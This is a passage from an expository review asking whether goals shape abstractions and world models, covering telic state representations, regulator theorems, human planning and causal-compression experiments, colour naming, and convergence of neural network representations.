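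These problems are small, since seven computers have only 128 joint states. The experiments are good evidence that much of the detail is unnecessary for a single goal, but each problem has one fixed reward, so they don't test what happens when the goal changes.

### When goals define the states

So far, the 24 states came first and the goals determined which of them to merge. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) starts with the goal instead, and makes the proposal in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* more precise. An *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal is a preference between probability distributions over experiences, and a *telic state* is a set of distributions that the agent finds equally desirable. If the goal is to get out of a maze, two ways of wandering through it belong to the same telic state when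 they have the same chance of reaching the exit. Real agents can't detect tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues count distributions as equivalent when their chances differ by no more than a threshold ε.

A small ε creates many narrow telic states, which may be hard to reach for an agent that can change its behaviour only a little at a time. Amir and colleagues measure each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new behaviour. If a telic state is too far away, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one, so the agent refines its goal and its description of the world in the same step.

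They illustrate this with an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line, starting at 0, and whose goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and avoid finishing between −3 and −1. They report that if the centre of the target moves from 2 to 2.5, an agent that can change its behaviour by at most 1 bit per step can no longer reach it, and that adding an intermediate telic state makes it reachable. Their own formulas don't seem to support this. If the agent halves the spread of its steps and drifts slightly to the right, the change takes about 0.46 bits, and the agent is then 21 percentage points more likely to finish in the new target than in the region it should avoid, well above the threshold of 10 points. The example explains the method well enough, but it isn't evidence that agents need the extra state.

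If states are defined this way, abstraction trivially needs a goal, since no states exist before there is a preference. This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but two agents with different goals then have no description in common, and when a goal changes, the old states may lack the information needed for the new one. For example, the telic states of a robot that had only ever wanted to charge would not include the lamp.

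### Can an agent with many goals do without an accurate model?

Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, proves a theorem about regulators, which keep a system under control, as a thermostat does. As the forum post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains, the theorem shows only that the best regulator without needless randomness always responds to the same system state in the same way. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. People have cited it as proof that successful agents need world models, but a device that just copies its input would count as a "model" by the theorem's standard. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such a permissive definition covers systems that don't use an internal model at all, so the theorem provides no evidence that agents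 need one.

Wentworth's replacement, the *Gooder Regulator theorem*, adds a memory. The agent makes a first observation, stores something about it, and only later learns which decision it faces. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The agent makes the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives in at least two instalments, and the agent has to remember the first until it decides.
3. The agent stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
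4. The possible decisions are varied enough. Whenever two first observations justify different beliefs about the system, at least one of the decisions has a different best answer for each.

Under these conditions, the memory must distinguish two observations exactly when they justify different beliefs, meaning different probabilities for the system's states. Storing a difference between observations that justify the same beliefs would waste memory, because the same response is best in every case. When the beliefs differ, the fourth condition guarantees a decision in which the agent would do worse by confusing the observations.

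For example, suppose the robot sees the lamp through fog. One view makes it 70% sure that the lamp is green, and another makes it 80% sure. If its only later decision is whether to press the button, it can treat the two views as the same, since green is more likely in both cases. But suppose someone may later offer it a bet that costs 0.75 and pays 1 if the lamp was green. The robot should accept at 80% and refuse at 70%, so it has to remember which view it had. If the price could be anything between 0 and 1, the robot would have to distinguish every probability.

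*Natural Abstraction* adds the qualification that the memory by itself doesn't contain these probabilities. It could hold just the label A or B, and in a different kind of fog the same two labels could go with 60% and 90%. The robot has to respond to the labels differently in the two kinds of fog, so the missing information is in its policy. The memory and the policy together have to reflect the correct beliefs, and the policy's part could be built in before the robot looks at anything.

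The theorem also assumes that the "system" is already defined. If no decision will ever depend on the screen, the screen isn't part of the system and the robot should forget it. A wide range of decisions therefore requires accurate beliefs, but only about the things those decisions concern.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about agents that act over many steps. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Its goal can be any sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest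 sequence. They also assume that for every goal of depth at most *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watch its first action. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that moving right from position 2 sometimes fails. We tell it either to wait first and then succeed in at most *k* of its next 100 attempts to move right from there, or to press the button first and then succeed in more than *k*. An ideal robot chooses whichever goal it's more likely to achieve. If moving right works 80% of the time, the robot presses the button when *k* is 79 and waits when *k* is 80. The value of *k* at which it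 switches reveals the probability, without anyone looking inside the robot or asking it for a prediction.

With P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the formula gives an error of at most 0.06. Goals ten times as deep reduce this to about 0.02. For an event with probability 0.01, goals of depth 101 allow an error of nearly 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent can be quite wrong about rare events.

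Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action needs no such model. It only has to rank its actions by how likely they are to succeed. It can know that moving right is more likely than waiting to get it to the charger, without knowing either probability.

The experiment used a world with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate, with average error shrinking roughly as 1/√n. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

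The theorem is about information that the policy contains. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The model it guarantees covers only the states that can appear in goals, which in their setting is all of them. If we gave the robot only goals about its position, we could apply the theorem to a world with four states. The policy of a robot that was excellent at long sequences of movements would then contain an accurate model of the corridor, but could contain no information about the lamp.

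Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows how much depends on the choice of goals. He extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and don't see the full state, as long as δ is below one half. For agents that always see the full state and never choose at random, he also proves that choices between two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent has to know the odds to choose well, though it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result would no longer follow, and an agent that always saw the same thing could be perfect without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes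 adds that the result might also fail if the agent's time were limited, since his proof gives the agent unlimited time to wander at random.

### Fitness and accuracy

Researchers who study the evolution of perception similarly disagree about whether natural selection favours seeing the world accurately. In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman simulated creatures competing for territories. Those that perceived only how useful a territory was could drive out those that perceived how much of a resource it contained. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues later generalised the argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021).

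Suppose, for example, that territories have water levels from 1 to 8, all equally likely. Drought and flooding are both harmful, so the payoffs for the eight levels are 0, 2, 4, 6, 6, 4, 2 and 0. A creature inspects two territories, perceives one bit about each, and picks one of them. If it perceives whether the level is low (1–4) or high (5–8), it gets 3 on average, the same as picking at random. If it perceives whether the level is moderate (3–6) or extreme, it gets 4 on average. The better perception groups 1 with 8, even though they are the two most different levels.

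In *Flexible goals require that inflexible perceptual systems produce veridical representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues questioned whether this applies to creatures with several goals. They point out that a person may look at a stick to judge whether it would burn well or make a good weapon, and that the stick doesn't look very different when the goal changes. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving accurately disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

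Suppose the creature sometimes wants water to float a raft, in which case a territory's payoff is its water level. Knowing whether the level is moderate or extreme doesn't help with this goal, since both groups average 4.5, but knowing whether it is low or high raises the average payoff from 4.5 to 5.5. The creature can do as well at each task as the better one-bit perception would by combining the two distinctions into their common refinement, the groups 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Together these groups track the water level fairly accurately, even though neither goal rewards accuracy for its own sake.

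Both sets of simulations can therefore be right. In both, selection favors perception only for its usefulness, but they differ in how many uses a fixed perceptual system has to serve. The result also depends on the goals being independent. If the creature's second goal had been to avoid drowning its crops, it might have needed no distinction beyond moderate and extreme. And if it could retune its senses every time its goal changed, one bit would be enough for each goal, and it would never need the accurate gauge.

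## Do people's concepts follow their goals?

People can't change how their eyes work for each task, but they may be able to choose which parts of a scene to keep in mind. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a task and then asking what they remember about things that did and didn't affect it.

### Planning a route through a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues asked people to steer a dot to a goal in twelve mazes, each on an 11 × 11 grid. Every maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles, all in plain view. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of every obstacle.

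The model behind the experiment describes a planner who doesn't want to think about all seven obstacles. It scores each possible simplification of the maze in four steps:

1. Keep some of the obstacles and pretend that the others don't exist.
2. Find the best route through that simplified maze.
3. Follow the route in the real maze, losing a point for every step.
4. Subtract another point for every obstacle kept.

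Suppose the left route to the goal takes 10 steps but is blocked by an obstacle, while the right route takes 12 steps and is clear. A planner who ignores the obstacle will go left and push against it, losing a point at every step. A planner who remembers it will go right and score about −13, losing 12 points for the steps and 1 for remembering the obstacle. Remembering another obstacle beside the right route would lower the score to −14 without changing the plan. The obstacle on the left is therefore worth remembering, even though it may be nowhere near the route the planner takes.

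With seven obstacles, there are 2^7 = 128 simplifications. The model scores all of them and assumes that people mostly use the best ones. Including one needless obstacle makes a simplification about 22,000 times less likely. The prediction for each obstacle is the total probability of the simplifications that include it.

The awareness ratings of 161 participants fitted these predictions, but another possible explanation was that people simply notice whatever is close to their path. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four "critical" mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the plan but were far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared as soon as the participant moved, so participants had to plan before moving. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was the real one.

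The table shows how much worse a statistical account of the answers became when either the model's predictions or distance from the route was left out. The account also included other rival predictors, such as how often a step-by-step search for a route would run into each obstacle. The numbers are increases in AIC, a measure of poor fit that penalises extra predictors.

| What participants reported | Without the model | Without distance from the route |
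| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1,080 |
| Awareness, obstacles hidden while moving | 280 | 508 |
| Awareness, two steps after planning | 204 | 244 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 |
| Correct position, critical mazes | 112 | 6 |

In the original mazes, distance explained more than usefulness did, and usefulness was clearly the better explanation only in the mazes designed to separate the two.

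Two control groups ruled out some simpler explanations. One looked at the critical mazes for as long as the original participants had, but while waiting for a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along the original participants' routes, making the same moves without planning them. The model still helped explain the original participants' memories after Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups' answers. Planning evidently affects what people remember, although this doesn't establish that they choose a simplified maze *before* they plan.

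### Choosing a map or bumping into walls

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that choosing the best simplified maze in advance would take more work than planning with every obstacle, because knowing exactly how good a simplification is requires testing it against the full maze. Ho and colleagues used the calculation of the best simplification as a standard for what an ideal planner would keep. They did not claim that people score all 128 simplifications, and they left open how people might approximate that calculation.

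Chen and colleagues propose that people start with almost nothing in mind and add obstacles as they meet them, without having to calculate what each one is worth. A person imagines moving along a route and checks the next step against the picture. If something is in the way, the person adds it to the mental map and plans again. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while may drop out of memory.

This explains the maze data at least as well. For memory in the critical mazes, the two theories fit almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for Chen's and 0.93 for Ho's. The difference is larger in the experiments where the obstacles were invisible until the participant moved a mouse over them. Chen's correlation there was 0.88 in the original mazes and 0.95 in the critical ones, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho's.

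To separate the theories, Chen and colleagues used a different task, in which fifty people saw a ball above an arrangement of bumpers and predicted which of five buckets it would land in. Some bumpers were certain to be hit, but the ball would almost always have landed in the same bucket without them. Others had only about an even chance of being hit, but a hit would change the bucket. An ideal planner would remember the second kind and forget the first, because only the second kind affects the answer. People instead remembered the first kind and forgot the second. Their memory for the bumpers correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time predictions and at −0.65 with those from Ho's model.

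That result comes from a small sample of people and from scenes built to make the theories disagree, but a further experiment supports the same reading. Chen and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical scenes by swapping the entrance and exit of a teleporter, which sent the ball past different objects. People remembered an object's position 69% of the time if the ball hit it, and no better than chance if it didn't. So the layout of the picture can't explain what they remembered.

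In this account, the goal is the reason people imagine the ball's path. The imagined path then determines which bumpers they remember, regardless of how much each one matters to the goal, so they can remember a bumper that doesn't affect the score. A bounded agent that lacks the computation to work out which details are valuable may have to keep the ones it comes across.

People's awareness of an obstacle also depends on where it is. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed Ho's awareness ratings and collected new ones while tracking participants' eyes. People were more aware of an obstacle when they were aware of its nearest neighbours, even if it had no bearing on the route. Averaging the predictions of Ho's model over a "spotlight" of three squares improved its fit in all three datasets. People's awareness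 also came closer to the ideal when the useful obstacles were all on the left or all on the right, probably because people can attend to one side of their view more easily than to scattered places.

A planner with the same goal but a differently shaped spotlight of attention would therefore keep different obstacles. Oddly, participants finished faster on trials where their awareness was further from the ideal. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspect that having the useful obstacles on one side affected both speed and awareness, but they say this needs more work.

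### Merging causes

Leaving out an obstacle is a simple kind of abstraction. In *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, Kinney and Lombrozo studied another kind, in which people can treat two different causes as one. This kind is closer to the partitions in earlier sections.

Their participants read about an imaginary insect, the Bricofly, whose larvae sometimes develop blue wings. In one version, this happens to 85% of larvae in warm, humid tanks, 70% in warm, dry tanks and 1% in cold tanks, whether humid or dry. Participants then rated how good it would be to include certain statements in a summary, such as that raising the larvae in a warm tank causes blue wings, or that raising them in a warm, humid tank does.

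The shorter statement merges humid and dry. Its information loss is the number of bits about wing colour that are lost by forgetting the humidity, assuming all four kinds of tank are equally common. The table combines two experiments, with 450 and 483 participants, and each participant saw only one set of percentages.

| Blue wings in warm tanks, humid / dry | Bits lost by merging | Share who rated "warm" above "warm, humid" |
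| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% / 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85% / 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98% / 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 55% / 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 85% / 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 98% / 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

When humidity made no difference, the shorter statement got the higher average rating. As humidity mattered more, people favored the shorter statement less. A third experiment tested whether people were judging contrast, meaning how much more often the effect occurs with a cause than without it. It compared two sets of data that differed in contrast but not in the bits lost, and people's preference for the shorter statement was about the same in both.

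Kinney and Lombrozo think the participants in these experiments may have wanted to predict wing colour, so they may have had a goal even though they had no decision to make about Bricoflies. For someone with only that goal, the value of the lost information can simply be the number of bits lost, as in the information bottleneck.

For other goals, the value lost by merging categories can be out of proportion to the bits lost. In their example, a pharmacist has two types of a drug called Reptol and two types of another drug that hardly ever works. Suppose Type 1 Reptol helps 85% of patients and Type 2 helps 70%. A pharmacist who stocks anything that helps at least half of patients will take both, and can ignore the difference between them. One who requires 80% must distinguish them. Merging the two types loses about 0.01 bits in either pharmacy, but it leads to a bad decision only in the second.

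Kinney and Lombrozo's fourth experiment used materials like these and varied whether the lost detail would affect a decision. They report that people's preferences fitted the theory across all five experiments, which had 1,964 participants in total. In the fourth, they excluded 408 people who failed the comprehension checks and kept 372. The task was evidently confusing, but including everyone gave broadly similar results.

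A larger worry is that most of these experiments measured which sentences people approve of. Someone may know that humidity matters and still leave it out of a summary, just as the scout may remember the bluejays he didn't report. Kinney and Lombrozo assume that people who endorse a causal claim hold a matching causal model. This is plausible, but the ratings don't establish it. People also don't always favour the shortest adequate description. In earlier work that Kinney and Lombrozo mention, Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people preferred concrete explanations of single events even when the added detail didn't improve prediction.

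### Learning what matters

Memory errors are harder to explain as politeness. In *Learning with a Purpose* (2014), Wellen and Danks argued that people learn mainly what bears on their goal instead of trying to learn a complete model of the world. Shin and Gerstenberg tested a similar idea in *Learning what matters* by examining people's memory errors.

In the experiment, 482 people saw a machine that lit up only for certain objects, called "blickets". The objects were dark or light, and were either cubes or cylinders. Whether the machine lit up depended only on shape for some participants and only on colour for others. After 16 rounds of predicting whether the machine was on, the participants unexpectedly had to say which object they had just seen.

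When shape was what mattered, a person who had seen a dark cube and got the question wrong was more likely to choose the light cube than the dark cylinder. This difference was significant when participants didn't learn whether their last prediction was right (p = 0.01), but not quite significant when they did (p = 0.06). Shin and Gerstenberg acknowledge that participants might have remembered only their last answer, "on", and picked another object that would turn the machine on.

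People who had made only two predictions remembered the object correctly more often than those who had made 16. Another group also did better than those people, even though they too had made 16 predictions, with a machine that responded only to one combination of shape and colour. So the difference doesn't seem to come from seeing many objects and mixing them up. It seems that people can easily hold both features in mind and stop doing so once they learn that one is enough.

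*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) argues for a similar reading of experiments on perception. Someone who has to name the most common colour in a display of circles needs to know only that colour. If they know nothing about the other colours, they may have been able to form a more detailed representation but stopped attending to those colours or let the information fade. A poor memory for irrelevant details is therefore weak evidence that people lack the capacity to represent them.

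### Words for colours

All of these tasks lasted minutes and gave each person one thing to do. But millions of speakers with different goals share the same words, and colour words are the best-studied case. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) analysed how speakers of American English and of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 colour chips.

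They treated naming as a case of the information bottleneck, which compresses one variable while keeping information about another. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. The *complexity* of a vocabulary is the number of bits its words carry about the speaker's colour. Its *accuracy* measures how well the listener can reconstruct that colour.

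A vocabulary of a given complexity can only be so accurate, and the languages in the study came close to that limit. Much of the variation between them matched differences in one number, the weight on accuracy relative to complexity. This is good evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient, but efficiency depends on how similar colours look, which is largely the same for people with normal colour vision, and on how often speakers need to talk about each colour.

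These inputs can have the same effect. Suppose a language has two words for a row of six shades, and the listener's penalty is the squared distance between the shade the speaker meant and the average shade for the word. The first word covers either two shades or three.

| | First word covers shades 1–2 | First word covers shades 1–3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even spacing, equal need | 0.92 | 0.67 |
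| Even spacing, shades 1–3 needed ten times as often | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Shades 1, 2 and 3 look twice as far apart, equal need | 1.17 | 1.67 |

If the shades are evenly spaced and people talk about them equally often, the boundary should be in the middle. It moves to the same place if people talk more about the first three shades or if those shades look more different from each other. You can't tell which is the cause from the boundary's position alone.

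Zaslavsky and colleagues took similarity from a standard colour space, which represents how different two colours look to people. They had no direct measure of need, so they estimated it from the naming data. Because the same data helped set one of the inputs, the close fit is somewhat weaker evidence about need.

Gibson and colleagues had found that languages describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and that the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured. They concluded that communicative need shapes colour words. *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need* (2019), by Zaslavsky and colleagues, found that the structure of perception could explain the difference between warm and cool colours on its own. But it also found signs of communicative need in the naming data that perception alone didn't predict.

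In *What we talk about when we talk about colors* (2021), Twomey and colleagues used colour-naming data to estimate how much speakers of different languages need to talk about each colour. The most needed colours tended to be those of conspicuous objects such as ripe fruit, and part of the variation between languages correlated with where their speakers live. The match with fruit is evidence from outside the naming data that the estimates reflect need. Without such evidence, they could instead reflect anything missing from the measure of perception, such as borrowed words or the dyes available to a society.

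Perception seems to explain most of the similarities between colour vocabularies, and need helps to explain the differences. Need is a goal only in the sense of a score for a whole community. A decorator who has to tell forty shades of white apart doesn't change what "white" means, but usually adds words or uses numbers on a chart.

### When the question changes

People keep using the same colour words after their goals change, and Shin and Gerstenberg's second experiment suggests that they can also keep using groupings they learned in a few minutes.

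The 359 participants watched blocks slide down ramps and stop at one of four positions. They had to predict whether each block would cross a finish line between positions 2 and 3. They then got an unexpected question about exactly where each block stopped. When people gave the wrong position for a block that stopped next to the line, an estimated 90% of their errors were on the correct side of the line. They mistook position 2 for position 1 much more often than for position 3, although both were equally far away. After four practice rounds instead of 16, the figure was already 73%.

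People still answered according to the old grouping, even though the new question made it nearly useless. This could be habit, or they may have lost information, since people can't recall an exact position they never stored. Any loss was only partial, because they kept a good deal of detail that the task didn't require. In a version with the line between positions 3 and 4, people identified the exact position 51% of the time for the three positions short of the line, compared with 25% for guessing.

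Moving the line also changed which mistakes people made. When they confused position 2 with another position, they now chose 3 more often than 1, the opposite of before. Shin and Gerstenberg take this as a sign that people build an abstraction to suit the task. That explains why 3 became an acceptable mistake, but not why people chose it more often than 1, since both were now on the same side of the line as 2. When the right answer was 3, people chose 2 over 4 only 59% of the time, which could be chance. A visible line might also act as a landmark, so that people remember which side a block stopped on whatever they have to predict.

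It is debatable whether the goal created a concept here. Nobody would have grouped positions as "past the line" without the line, and the grouping treats as the same positions that people can easily tell apart. But the instructions supplied this grouping, and the participants already understood finish lines. The mazes likewise came divided into obstacles, and the Bricofly reports came with words for warm and humid. In each case the goal influenced which ready-made distinctions people kept, but they didn't have to invent any.

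A stronger test would use shapes that people have no words for and reward two groups of participants for sorting the same shapes differently. If each group became better at seeing the distinction it was rewarded for, and still saw it in a later task that didn't reward it, the goal would have created a lasting concept. The ramps could provide a simpler test of persistence. Each participant saw the finish line in only one place, so nobody knows how quickly their mistakes would have changed if the line had moved halfway through.

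## Do neural networks trained for different goals learn the same concepts?

Experimenters can change a neural network's goal while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with a person. For example, they can take two identical untrained networks and train both on the same million photographs, one to name the objects and the other to fill in missing patches. Only the *training objective*, the score that training improves, differs. If both networks group the photographs in the same way, the similarity must come from the photographs or the design of the networks.

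Most published comparisons are less controlled than this because they use existing networks, which usually differ in objective, data, architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts) and training method at once.

### How similar are two networks?

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The fifth number in one network's list need not correspond to the fifth number in another's, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents similarly.

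One measure of how similar two networks are is the overlap between nearest neighbours. Suppose the two pictures closest to a husky are a wolf and a malamute in one network, and a wolf and a sledge in the other. The networks share one of the two neighbours, so they score 0.5 for the husky. The overall score is the average over all pictures. Another measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs and gives 1 for a perfect match.

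Unrelated networks can get high CKA scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA tends to rise with the length of the lists of numbers that represent each input. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the score expected by chance. For 1,024 inputs, two networks that represented each input by 1,024 random numbers would score about 0.5, and with 8,192 random numbers about 0.89. Real networks have lower chance scores because their numbers are correlated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more layers to try.

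Architecture can make networks' representations look similar before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones.

A low score can also mislead. Suppose one network describes each input by two numbers, x and y, and another describes it by 10x and y. In the first network, the input (1, 0) is closer to (0, 0) than (0, 2) is, and in the second it is further. But you can work out either description from the other, so both networks keep the same information.

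Shi and colleagues found this in simple linear networks that learned to compress and reconstruct data. The networks had the same design and objective, and their data came from the same source. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met the standard for agreeing on which inputs were neighbours, however many examples they learned from. When training also penalised large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards, because the penalty discouraged needless stretching. With that many examples, the networks kept nearly the same information under either training method, even though the method changed which inputs were neighbours.

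### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks with different objectives, data and architectures are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly. They also gave language models the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images and gave vision models the images. Language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, though, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

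They propose three causes of convergence:

- *More tasks.* Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
- *More capacity.* If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it.
- *Simplicity.* Training favours simple solutions, especially in large networks, which leaves fewer solutions for them to end up with.

The letter carrier's eight houses show how additional tasks narrow the choice. Of the 4,140 partitions, 225 let a network tell odd from even. If it also has to tell low from high, 16 remain. If a third task separates the houses still grouped together, only the partition that keeps all eight apart is left.

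But these networks converge by discarding less and less information, which a network with room for only two groups cannot do. A bias toward simplicity can also make networks *less* alike when each has a single task. The simplest way to divide the eight houses is odd/even for a network that has to tell odd from even, but low/high for one that has to tell low from high. Without that bias, both networks might have kept all eight houses separate. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only systems that do well at many tasks, and that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

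They also prove that convergence happens in a simplified world. Their learners have to judge whether two observations, *a* and *b*, came from nearby moments or from random ones. For the best learner, the similarity between *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b))],

where P(a,b) is the probability that the two occur close together. With logarithms to base 2, things that occur together four times as often as chance have a similarity of 2. If every picture corresponds to exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions arrive at the same similarities. The data differ in this proof, but both learners have the same kind of objective, so it doesn't show that learners with different goals would agree.

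### Pictures and captions

Most of the later studies also compare vision models with language models, so they mainly test the effect of different data. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and corrected for chance by shuffling the captions. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close together, but not on how far apart things are.

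Shi and colleagues think the correction may have caused much of that fall, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the best match across all layers. When Shi and colleagues corrected the scores at fixed layers, CKA still rose with model size in all four language model families they tested. It is therefore an open question whether models are converging on distances.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model and a language model on increasing numbers of picture-caption pairs. The models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pairs and 0.8% with 15 million, which is still far above chance. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car.

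When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to form the same broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Natural latents would lead us to expect roughly this, since a picture and its caption both reveal the category. But information missing from the captions doesn't explain the whole difference, because longer captions stopped improving the match at 100 to 250 words.

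Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data agreed much better in the large collections, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62. One pair was DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. This suggests different objectives can lead to quite similar representations of pictures, but the two models also learned from different data.

Researchers disagree about whether language models will keep getting closer to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levelled off in recent language models as they improved at reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that agreement keeps increasing if the captions are clean and informative, although it is still well below agreement between models of the same kind of data. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces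 Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear transformation can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compares how language models and people trade compression against meaning. In its example, a person hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". That summary suits a worried parent, but a dog breeder might have remembered that the dog was a Labrador. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of human abstraction. Even a clear difference between people and language models wouldn't show that goals caused it, because people also have different senses, experiences and brains.

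### Changing only the objective

Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the objective by training networks on the same images with two scoring formulas. Both formulas reward a network for placing matching images close together and other images further apart, but they penalise errors differently.

Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised case with enough data, both kinds of network rank the distances between inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. If the squared distance between two inputs is D in one network, it is 2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))) in the other, where t is an adjustable setting. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.90. An agent that kept merging the closest groups would get the same groups from either network. However, it can take an enormous amount of data for the two orders to match. In simulations of the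 idealised case, none of 96 pairs of networks ranked the distances between eight inputs in exactly the same order after 268 million examples, and 94 did after 17 billion.

Real image networks didn't follow the prediction. With 500,000 training images, all 64 pairs with different objectives failed the standard for agreement on which inputs are neighbours. This is good evidence that even a small change to the objective can affect how a network arranges its inputs. But two networks can give an input different neighbours and still keep the same information, as the linear networks showed, so the result doesn't establish that these networks dropped different distinctions.

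### Adding tasks

Researchers can also vary the number of tasks a network is trained on. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) found that networks trained on several tasks developed abstract representations. They call a representation "abstract" if it lets a network apply what it learns in one context to another, whether or not it discards information. For example, if a network represents shape in the same way for red and blue objects, it can learn to recognise red cubes and then recognise blue ones without further training. Johnston and Fusi's networks could learn new tasks from a few examples, and they developed abstract representations under both supervised learning, where the network sees correct answers, and reinforcement learning.

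*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) investigated when this happens. The networks' inputs depended on underlying quantities that the networks had to infer. To test whether the representation was abstract, the researchers fitted a simple decoder to read these quantities from the network, using three quarters of the range of possible values, and then tested it on the remaining quarter. The decoder explained 96% of the variation there, compared with 97% in the range it had seen. This gap shrank as the number of tasks increased.

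This worked when the tasks together covered all the underlying quantities. The variety of goals matters more than their number, as it did for the robot in the corridor.

An experiment with logic gates gives some support to Huh and colleagues' idea that more tasks leave fewer solutions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes tiny networks that learned between one and six gates, such as NOR and NAND, from the same two inputs. The researchers counted how many different explanations of a network's computation fit its behaviour and internal activity. The number fell as they added tasks, up to four, and didn't change significantly after that. However, they counted explanations of each network, which isn't the same as counting the solutions that different networks find.

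### Predicting well without the expected concepts

Networks can also score well on the same training objective in very different ways. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in positions, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Across five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. The search found the correct law every time for a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

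The network only had to predict positions, and it evidently did so without a general concept of force. The test may have been a little unfair, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. But the network also did poorly at learning other simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. This doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents, which guarantees an accurate model only if an agent succeeds at a wide range of long goals.

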